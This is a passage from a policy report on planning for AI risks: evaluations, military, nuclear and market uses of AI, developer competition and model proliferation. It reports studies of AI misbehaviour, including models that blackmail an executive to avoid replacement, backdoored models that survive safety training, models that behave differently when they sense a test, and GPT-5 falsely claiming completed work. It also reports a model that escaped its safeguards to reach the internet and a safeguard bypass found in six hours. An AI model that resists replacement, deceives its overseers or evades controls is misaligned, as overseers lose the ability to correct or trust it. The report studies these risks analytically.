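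Outside evaluators can also correct a company's judgement. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. The same caution applies to the informal polls in METR's November report, in which users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

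The public could not check most of the November findings because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. This is a reasonable argument against publication, but a much weaker one against showing the evidence to government staff with security clearances. Those staff would have good reason to look because, according to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs.

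Evaluators also need enough time, and somebody needs the power to act on what they find. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to find a method that bypassed the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not verify the final version. No rule required OpenAI to delay the release until AISI had done so.

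Monitoring after release finds things that testers did not think of, because far more people try far more uses. But it usually finds them late. For example, Anthropic discovered the Chinese spying campaign of 2025 after the attacks had begun. Developers also cannot monitor open-weight models that run on other people's computers.

Tests of American models give some warning of what foreign models will be able to do. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said in April that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer. If that lag is typical, an ability found in an American model will probably appear in a Chinese one about one doubling later, which leaves very little time to prepare. Once a foreign developer publishes a model's weights, a government can test it within weeks. It needs intelligence to learn about models that are kept secret. Chip purchases and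 new data centres could reveal a large project early, but not what the resulting model will be able to do. The developer's internal test results would be far more useful for that, but they are also far harder to obtain.

None of these sources is likely to give three years' notice of a specific ability, so planners also need to respond faster. Egan and colleagues recommend contingency plans for AI risk scenarios so that officials can make policy more quickly. If drafting the rules, settling the legal authority and choosing suppliers in advance cuts a government's remaining work from three years to one, task length grows eightfold during that work instead of 512-fold.

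## What can go wrong when AI is built into weapons, command systems and markets?

A government knows when AI is entering its own weapons and command systems, because it makes that decision itself. The US military is adopting AI quickly. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for using commercial AI models, had 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. They use it for everything from office work to combat operations. In financial markets, thousands of private firms make similar decisions separately.

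An ordinary mistake by a model could cause a catastrophe if its supervisors missed it and the weapons or markets connected to the model reacted before anyone intervened. This could happen without a terrorist or an agent acting without authority. Accidents of this kind have killed few people so far, but the worst possible outcome, a nuclear war that begins with a false warning, would be among the largest catastrophes a planner has to consider.

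### Faults in the machine

A system is robust if it still works in conditions its makers didn't plan for. In February 1991 an American Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The battery had run for about 100 hours without a restart, much longer than its designers expected, and a tiny rounding error in its clock had grown to a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place.

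Systems that learn from examples can fail in stranger ways. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI alignment in national security, describes a program trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved it, the program ignored the coin and ran to the right. Similarly, a model trained to recognise tanks from pictures taken in snow might have learned to look for snow instead. War is especially likely to produce unfamiliar conditions because the enemy tries to create them.

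A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of 200 vehicles it labels hostile with 90% confidence, about 180 should be hostile. If only 140 are, a commander who accepts one error in ten will attack 60 vehicles that are not hostile instead of 20. Testers therefore have to check a model's confidence as well as its average accuracy, and repeat the check in each new theatre of war.

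In an adversarial attack, someone alters a system's input to cause a mistake. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a plastic turtle with a surface pattern that made an image classifier label it a rifle from almost every angle. An army might try to hide a missile launcher from a drone in a similar way. Attackers could also tamper with a model before anyone uses it. CNAS cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety tests and kept their hidden behaviour through further safety training.

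Poor interpretability makes all of these faults harder to find. Engineers could trace the 1991 failure to the way the software calculated time. Most current AI runs on large neural networks, which can contain trillions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a targeting model mistook a bus for a missile launcher. Investigators can test the model on similar pictures, but they may never be sure they have found the cause.

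### Imperfect alignment and the case for speed

*Off Target* argues that misalignment needs separate attention from ordinary unreliability. Better vision will help a targeting model that makes mistakes because it cannot see well, but it will make a model that has learned to look for the wrong things more efficient at finding them. A misaligned model may also pass every test in which the right and wrong aims lead to the same behaviour, as the coin-collecting program did. Its errors are more likely to add up, because they all go in the same direction.

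CNAS relies on published tests, mostly from developers, and ran none of its own. In experiments that Anthropic reported in June 2025, models working in a simulated company discovered an executive's affair and regularly used it for blackmail to avoid being replaced. In some alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed parts of it associated with awareness of being tested. In conversations typical of real use, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes claimed to have done things that its written reasoning showed it had not done.

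These results concern models from 2025 in civilian settings, and CNAS acknowledges that misbehaviour in real use has been milder than in experiments. It also says that researchers have done little work on whether military settings make misalignment more likely, though it has plausible reasons to expect that they do. For example, developers train models to be honest and harmless, but military work involves secrecy, deception and force, so a model has to learn when each is authorised. Nobody has measured how large the effect is.

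The paper recommends exercises in which a team plays the part of a model working against its operators. It also recommends that agencies buy from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another and a single fault does not affect every system. It warns that if the government rejects models whose written reasoning reveals bad intentions, developers may train models to leave those intentions out, which would hide the problem.

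The Pentagon has put speed first. In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, told its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Leaders must remove "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification, and a new board will meet monthly with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. One project is to develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

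Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests, since METR's usually take a week or two. It is too short to design new tests for a particular military use, given that AISI needed five months to build its hardest cyber range. CNAS considers the strategy's urgency appropriate but wants more attention to alignment as models improve. The strategy compares two risks without estimating either. Its judgement is reasonable for a model that drafts supply orders, because staff can correct a bad order. It is much harder to defend for a model that recommends targets, yet the 30-day goal applies to both.

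### Too much trust and too little

Governments often promise to keep a person "in the loop" who must approve what a machine recommends. This helps only if the person notices the machine's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes people less likely to notice them.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from what the researchers described as an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

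People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with somewhat more and 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI therefore seems to make people more willing to defer to it, while a lot of knowledge makes them less willing. But the differences are modest, and changing an answer was often right.

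Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
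| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials compared | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all trials compared | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and views of AI. Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment can't prove it, because the public took the test three years earlier and the cadets were volunteers. No lives depended on the answers, and the experiment didn't test for one kind of automation bias, failing to act because the machine has raised no alarm.

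Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated, but the advice was right or wrong at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Officers who base their trust on testing need test reports they can believe, and this is a reason to be careful about treating tests as blockers.

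Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Some participants may have done so because they were confident in their first answer. Too much distrust of a system can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

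*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that keeping a human in the loop creates a false sense of security and sometimes adds danger. For example, the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the flight computer sets the jet's angle more reliably than a pilot can.

People also need time to check targets, because someone with only a few seconds for each one can do little more than accept what the AI suggests. With the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help identify targets, an American unit of 20 people has matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. At the same pace of attack, each person handles about 100 times as many targets, which leaves far less time to check each one.

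### Why better automation can leave people less prepared

Skills fade when people stop using them, which researchers call deskilling. Some of the best recent evidence comes from a 2025 study of doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the tool, the doctors found growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before its introduction. The study was observational, so other factors may have contributed to the drop. An air-defence crew could be more vulnerable to deskilling than these doctors, who see real cases every week.

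Automating more of a job improves routine performance but leaves people less able to cope when the automation fails. This is called the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. Onnasch and colleagues found this pattern in 2014 when they combined the results of 18 experiments. Operators of highly automated systems get less practice and know less about what the machine was doing just before it failed. They also have little reason to check a machine that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

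Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and fails in 100 of them. The staff are alert and catch 80 of the failures, so 20 cause harm. Engineers then make the system five times as reliable, so it fails in only 20 cases. But the staff have come to trust it and catch only four of the failures, so 16 cause harm, just a fifth fewer than before. These numbers are invented, but they show why funding for better models should come with funding for exercises in which the model fails without warning.

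### One false alarm a year

Warning systems also look for very rare events, so even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system screens 10,000 events a year, such as rocket launches and odd radar signals, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being an attack. That makes 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century. If one event in 10,000 triggers a false alarm, the system will produce about one false alarm a year. Even if it never misses an attack, and so classifies 99.99% of events correctly, only 0.01 / (0.01 + 1), or about 1%, of its alarms will be real.

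| System | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, false alarm in 1 event in 10,000 | 1 | 1% |
| One sensor, false alarm in 1 event in a million | 0.01 | 50% |
| Two independent sensors of the first kind, which must agree | 0.0001 | 99% |
| The same two sensors, if 1% of false alarms have a cause that affects both | 0.01 | 50% |

Hardly any operator of the second system would ever have handled an alarm, because it raises one only about once in 50 years. Adding a second sensor helps more, as long as it fails for different reasons. Warning systems therefore combine satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, with ground radar. If both fed their data into the same AI model, or into two models trained on similar data, much of the benefit could disappear.

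### How a small failure spreads

Tight coupling, in which one part of a system affects another before people can intervene, turns local mistakes into large ones. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents, which he called "normal accidents", are inevitable in systems that are both tightly coupled and too complex for anyone to foresee how failures will interact. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects AI agents to make these accidents a regular part of life, because the agents act fast and unpredictably inside systems that are already complex.

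On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the electronic check that should have identified it as friendly failed. The Patriot crew lacked full communications with headquarters and had about a minute to decide. Ten days later, another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an incoming missile and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of relying on the automated settings.

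The classification, the identification check and the decision to fire depended on one another so closely that nobody had time to correct a mistake in the classification. More time would have saved the Tornado, but if the target had been a real missile, it could have destroyed the battery during the wait. Designers accept tight coupling in air defence for this reason. AI cannot remove this dilemma, but it could make the first classification more accurate.

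The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how much a short pause can help when waiting is safe. An American fund company used a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to share prices, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster as trading volume rose, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders' programs then raised the volume by trading contracts back and forth among themselves, so the fund company's program sold even faster. Share indices, already down 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes. Then the futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour.

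The crash was also a failure of robustness. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, and the program relied on this when it was no longer true. The market recovered quickly, so the crash was far from a catastrophe. To cause a lasting crisis, a crash would have to spread to the institutions that hold people's savings and lend to businesses.

Borrowing is one way this could happen. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of shares, bought with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of loans, and its lenders insist that it keep this ratio. If prices fall by 5%, the shares are worth $95 million, and only $5 million of that is the fund's own money. To return to the old ratio, it must sell $45 million of shares, almost half its holdings. If many funds do this at once, prices fall further, others have to sell, and the losses can reach banks.

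AI could make such chains more likely if many firms use similar models and react to bad news in the same way. The Bank of England warned of this in 2025, but no financial crisis has yet begun this way. Trading halts give people time to think and find buyers, but they can't cover a bank's losses. Capital reserves and limits on borrowing therefore matter at least as much, whether or not a fund uses AI.

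### Nuclear command and early warning

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

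An AI system might have recognised that sunlight caused the warning, or it might have presented the warning with a fluent explanation that Petrov would have found harder to doubt. His successors would have little time to decide, since a missile takes only about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These commitments do not rule out using a model to interpret the satellite data, summarise the intelligence or draft the options that a leader sees. Two studies from 2026 examined which choices language models might favour.

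In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic strikes or worse | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
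| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes the models look more willing to start an all-out war than they were. Of the three cases, only Gemini's was deliberate. In the other two, GPT-5.2 made an extreme choice, and a feature of the simulation that mimics accidents changed it to the most extreme one. The effect of time pressure is more worrying. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, although Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other differences between the scenarios. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

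Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend an action in 151 expert-written scenarios. They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Threats were much more common, and the share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

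The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Payne counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 15 turns on average, and a 2% chance of nuclear use at each decision becomes a 26% chance over 15 decisions (1 − 0.98^15). A large gap remains, but Payne's games also gave each model an opponent that escalated and a contest to win, which may have encouraged risks that a model would not recommend in a single piece of advice.

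Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers were unstable. When asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness, so another setting might give steadier answers. Steadier answers aren't necessarily safer, though, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers on behalf of North Korea and 10% on behalf of the United States, though part of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

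Neither study can predict what would happen in a real crisis. Both tested models that developers have since replaced, without the documents, instructions and human colleagues that a military system would have. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their figures don't show whether the models are more aggressive than officials would be. Their multiple-choice format also left out steps such as consulting allies or asking for more information. The instability is still a practical warning, because a leader who asks only once does not learn that the next attempt might have recommended the opposite. Staff can easily repeat a question many times, and should report any disagreement among the answers along with the advice.

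### Should military AI meet older safety standards?

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, thinks militaries already have the right approach to safety and are abandoning it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, its researchers Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", by which they mean using established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" for much weaker checks. In safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept from a particular use of a technology, and engineers then have to show that the system stays below that limit. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, requires engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the rest.

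The early history of nuclear power supports the argument. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000. Americans developed such limits during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and West do not accept that competition with China rules them out now. They also object to who is deciding how much risk is acceptable. In a democracy, they argue, elected representatives and regulators should make that decision, and technical experts should measure the risk.

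These standards would be very hard for current AI to meet. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. As a general rule, the number of trials needed is three divided by the failure rate, so a limit of one in a million would need three million. If the military replaces the model every month, it has to repeat much of this testing each time. Khlaaf and West could fairly say that a system that cannot pass does not belong in a weapon, while their opponents could say that the standard would keep useful AI out of combat altogether.

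The main reply is that delay also leads to deaths and weakens security. If AI helps a crew identify an incoming missile, the crew goes without that help for as long as testing continues. Commanders in the war against Iran reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that once took hours or days. Kahn wants adoption to be "neither too slow nor too careless", which is sensible but does not settle how much testing is enough.

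But accidents also weaken a military. Between the two Patriot shootings in 2003, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. An air-defence system that its own side fears is less useful than one that arrives a few months later and works. Jackson argues more broadly that a country that adopts AI later but handles its failures better could gain more in the end than one that adopts it first.

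The reply is therefore persuasive for systems whose mistakes people can notice and reverse, including most office work, logistics and much intelligence analysis. AI Now's argument is stronger where a mistake is immediate and permanent. Before a model helps to release weapons or warn of nuclear attack, its developers should have to show that it meets a numerical limit. If nobody can run enough trials to show this, commanders should use the model only in roles where its failure cannot cause an attack.

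### How much harm, and how much control?

Conventional military accidents and brief market crashes will usually fall well below the CNAS threshold for a catastrophe. The largest potential losses come from nuclear war, which could kill hundreds of millions of people. Suppose the yearly chance of a war that kills 100 million people is 1 in 1,000, which amounts to 100,000 expected deaths a year. If AI in warning and command systems raised that chance by 1%, to 1.01 in 1,000, it would add 1,000 expected deaths a year. Both probabilities are made up, and AI could also lower the risk by recognising false alarms, but even a small effect in either direction would matter a great deal.

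These risks are unusually tractable because governments directly control their own deployments. A defence ministry can keep a model out of a warning system without passing a law or persuading a company, and it can order its staff to train for failures. Kahn points out that militaries have far more control over their users than commercial firms do, and decades of experience with highly automated systems. The cheapest precautions are mostly rules and habits, such as separate models for separate sensors, repeated questions and exercises with deliberate errors. Legislators can help by putting the most important tests into law, because the Pentagon's new board can waive only requirements not set by statute. Congress has already required the department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models.

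The government has less control over markets, where regulators can set rules for trading and borrowing but do not choose each firm's models. It has the least control over other countries' nuclear forces, which American rules do not cover, yet a false alarm in Moscow or Beijing could be as dangerous to Americans as one in their own command centre. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such statements are easy to make and worth extending to early warning, but they are hard to verify because inspectors cannot check a command centre's software as easily as they can count missiles.

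## How do competition, safety culture and the spread of models change the risk?

AI developers, like governments, sometimes take risks because they fear falling behind a rival. This kind of competition can make many hazards more likely at once, and so can a weak safety culture, a small budget for safety research or the publication of a model, though none of these kills anyone directly. Suppose four hazards have expected losses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 deaths a year. A condition that makes all four 10% more likely adds 100 expected deaths a year, as many as the smallest hazard causes on its own. A planner who budgets only by hazard could easily miss such a condition.

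### Why two companies might both cut corners

Economists use a game called the prisoner's dilemma to explain how competitors can end up with a result that neither wants. Suppose two AI developers compete for a market worth 100. Each can test its models thoroughly or cut testing short to release them sooner. If both make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one cuts testing short, it takes 80 and its rival gets 20. Each developer that cuts testing short also adds a 10% chance of an accident that would cost each company 100, which lowers both companies' expected payoffs by 10.

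| Payoffs (A, B) | B tests thoroughly | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests thoroughly | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| A cuts testing | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

If B tests thoroughly, A gets 70 by cutting and 50 by testing. If B cuts, A gets 30 by cutting and 10 by testing. Whatever one developer does, the other does better by cutting, so both cut and get 30, although both would prefer the 50 they would each get if both tested. In general, a developer in this game cuts when the market share it gains, g (30 here), exceeds its own expected loss from the added danger, pL (10% of 100). Harm to the public affects the decision only if the law makes the developer pay for it.

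Both companies would instead test if the accident would cost each of them 400, because the expected loss from cutting would then be 40, more than the gain of 30. They would also test if customers avoided hastily tested models enough to bring g below 10, or if a regulator fined companies more than 20 for cutting.

Competing repeatedly can also give companies a reason to keep testing. Suppose each company tests as long as the other keeps testing, but cuts testing permanently once the other cuts it. A company that cuts first gains 20 now and loses 20 in every later round. It therefore has reason to keep testing if it values all the later rounds together at least as much as the current one. This stops working if companies can hide what they do, or if they expect a single round to decide everything, for example because the winner's AI will improve itself too quickly for anyone to catch up.

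In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between AI teams and found that the danger rose when teams knew one another's capabilities. What companies disclose therefore matters. Disclosing safety practices lets rivals see that a company is being careful, while disclosing progress may only show them that they are behind. OpenAI's plan to publish its models' perplexity would mostly reveal progress.

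### What the companies did in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped this. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A developer that paused alone would be in the position of the careful company that gets 10 in the table, although Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

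The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, points to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protections. The pledge also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger a costly pause. In the February change, Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to try to match any competitor's better ones if the cost was comparable. The change is therefore good evidence that Anthropic believed it was in a race, but weaker evidence that the race had made its models less safe.

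The autumn's events fit the simple game less well. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. News reports that month said safety concerns had led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. He called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

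In the game, no company would do this on its own. OpenAI's decisions could still reflect self-interest, because a model that escapes its controls endangers the company running it. In the game's terms, L was larger than OpenAI had thought. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way, but it may not have been very expensive. Its shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, although they also joined a major index and received a favourable rating from a broker that day.

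But the pauses were limited. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that Anthropic continued smaller research projects that will make up for some of the delay. By 18 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was ahead of every Google model on a widely used index, so OpenAI had stayed at the frontier despite shelving Astra's predecessor.

Google released four models in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The last of them scored only one point higher on the index than the model before it. The releases began less than three weeks after the four biggest AI developers had all endorsed a slower pace on the same day, which *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes as a break with years of feuds. Frequent releases are what one would expect to see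 in a race, but they don't prove that testing was careless, and small updates may need less of it.

OpenAI says that its September pause hurt its competitive position and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Restraint in the repeated game is fragile under these conditions. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that the company wants shared standards so that caution does not put a developer at a disadvantage. Competitors may not be free to arrange this among themselves, since competition authorities could treat a joint slowdown as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be legal.

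In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. The spread of safety frameworks offers some support for this. Anthropic published the first of its kind in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

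In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to go faster by competing for the lead, and that the "top" may still be far from safe. Amodei acknowledges the tension. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Companies can also copy a written policy much more easily than the care needed to follow it.

The evidence suggests that competition makes companies unwilling to promise a pause in advance and gives them a reason to keep any pause short, but does not stop them from pausing. A government should not count on voluntary restraint lasting much longer than the roughly six weeks that Anthropic has announced.

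### How fast is AI speeding up its own development?

In September Anthropic said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, but that it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. Both can be true, because the work that people still do limits the overall pace. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it s times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/s). With f at 26%, even an AI that worked instantly would make research only about 1.35 times as fast.

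| Share of work AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

METR later made a higher estimate, of a roughly twofold speed-up in a year, due mostly to AI. The formula leaves out AI's help with work that people lead, and researchers may use the time they save to try more ideas. The formula is most useful as a warning about later gains, because each further share of the work that AI takes over adds more speed than the last. Gains that are slow when AI does 26% of the work may therefore not stay slow when it does 80%.

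Faster progress also means that a developer who pauses falls further behind. If the length of the tasks a rival's models can do doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% during a six-week pause. If it doubled every two months, it would grow by about 61%. Pausing voluntarily could therefore become harder just when people most need time to check what the new models can do.

Amodei proposes slowing down the use of each new model in building the next one. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. That is just long enough to run METR's existing tests, but leaves little time to investigate a worrying result. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. That would be much more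 useful. A waiting period that applied to only one company would leave its rivals free to go ahead.

### How capabilities spread

Restraint at the leading companies helps less if others soon have the same capabilities. Chinese models have been about seven months behind the American frontier on average, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites this figure and adds two months because American companies often keep their best models private for a while before releasing them.

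| Comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight models behind leading closed ones, on cyber tasks (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones, by release date (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| The same, allowing for unreleased American models (ChinaTalk) | About 9 months |

These estimates measure different things, though they overlap because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. A planner concerned with cybercrime should use AISI's range, since criminals can download an open-weight model from any country.

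A developer cannot undo an open-weight release, because it cannot delete the copies other people have made. A dangerous ability discovered after release therefore stays available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. In 2023 Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Users can also remove a model's safety training. Researchers reported doing this the same year to one of Meta's later models for less than $200.

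Open models have considerable benefits. Outside researchers can study how they work and look for faults that their developers missed. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company, and a small security team can use one to defend its network without asking permission. Open models also lower prices and make it harder for a few companies to control the technology. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open models, and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

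That was a reasonable conclusion about the models of 2024. The case for openness is still strong for most models, but it is weaker for a model that is more capable than any other at cyberattacks or biology, because defenders might need months to prepare and an immediate open release would give them no time. A developer could give such a model to vetted defenders first and publish it later, which would preserve most of the benefits of openness.

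Companies can also copy a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic disclosed in February that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models, and a campaign it attributed to Alibaba in September involved 151 million. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut data collection by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them.

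Distillation changes the usual argument against slowing down, that China would catch up. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as their Chinese rivals. This should put them about 13 months ahead, but distillation cuts that lead by around half. If American companies held new models back for six months longer, Chinese companies would also wait about six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. The estimate relies on little evidence, and this reasoning applies better to delayed releases than to limits on computing power, which would shrink the American lead.

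It also assumes that nobody steals the models while they wait. A thief who takes a model's weights can remove its safeguards and do almost anything with it that the owner can. Anthropic thinks that models that can help experts make new kinds of biological weapon probably need security at roughly RAND's Level 4, which should protect their weights against theft by hostile states. In February, it changed this from a unilateral commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry. It has begun training sensitive models on isolated groups of computers.

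Spies may also steal plans and methods. The FBI recently charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in a room where executives discussed research and dealings with governments, according to Asianet Newsable. Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force used the case to warn of espionage but did not say a state was behind it. A government that wants companies to hold back dangerous models should help them with security first, or the delay could mainly benefit whoever steals the models.

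### Safety culture and spending

A company has a good safety culture if its staff report problems and its managers act on them, even when this delays a product. OpenAI's managers missed several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, but the company later gave outside investigators access to its records. Anthropic's staff can report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, and an outside party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its published reports.

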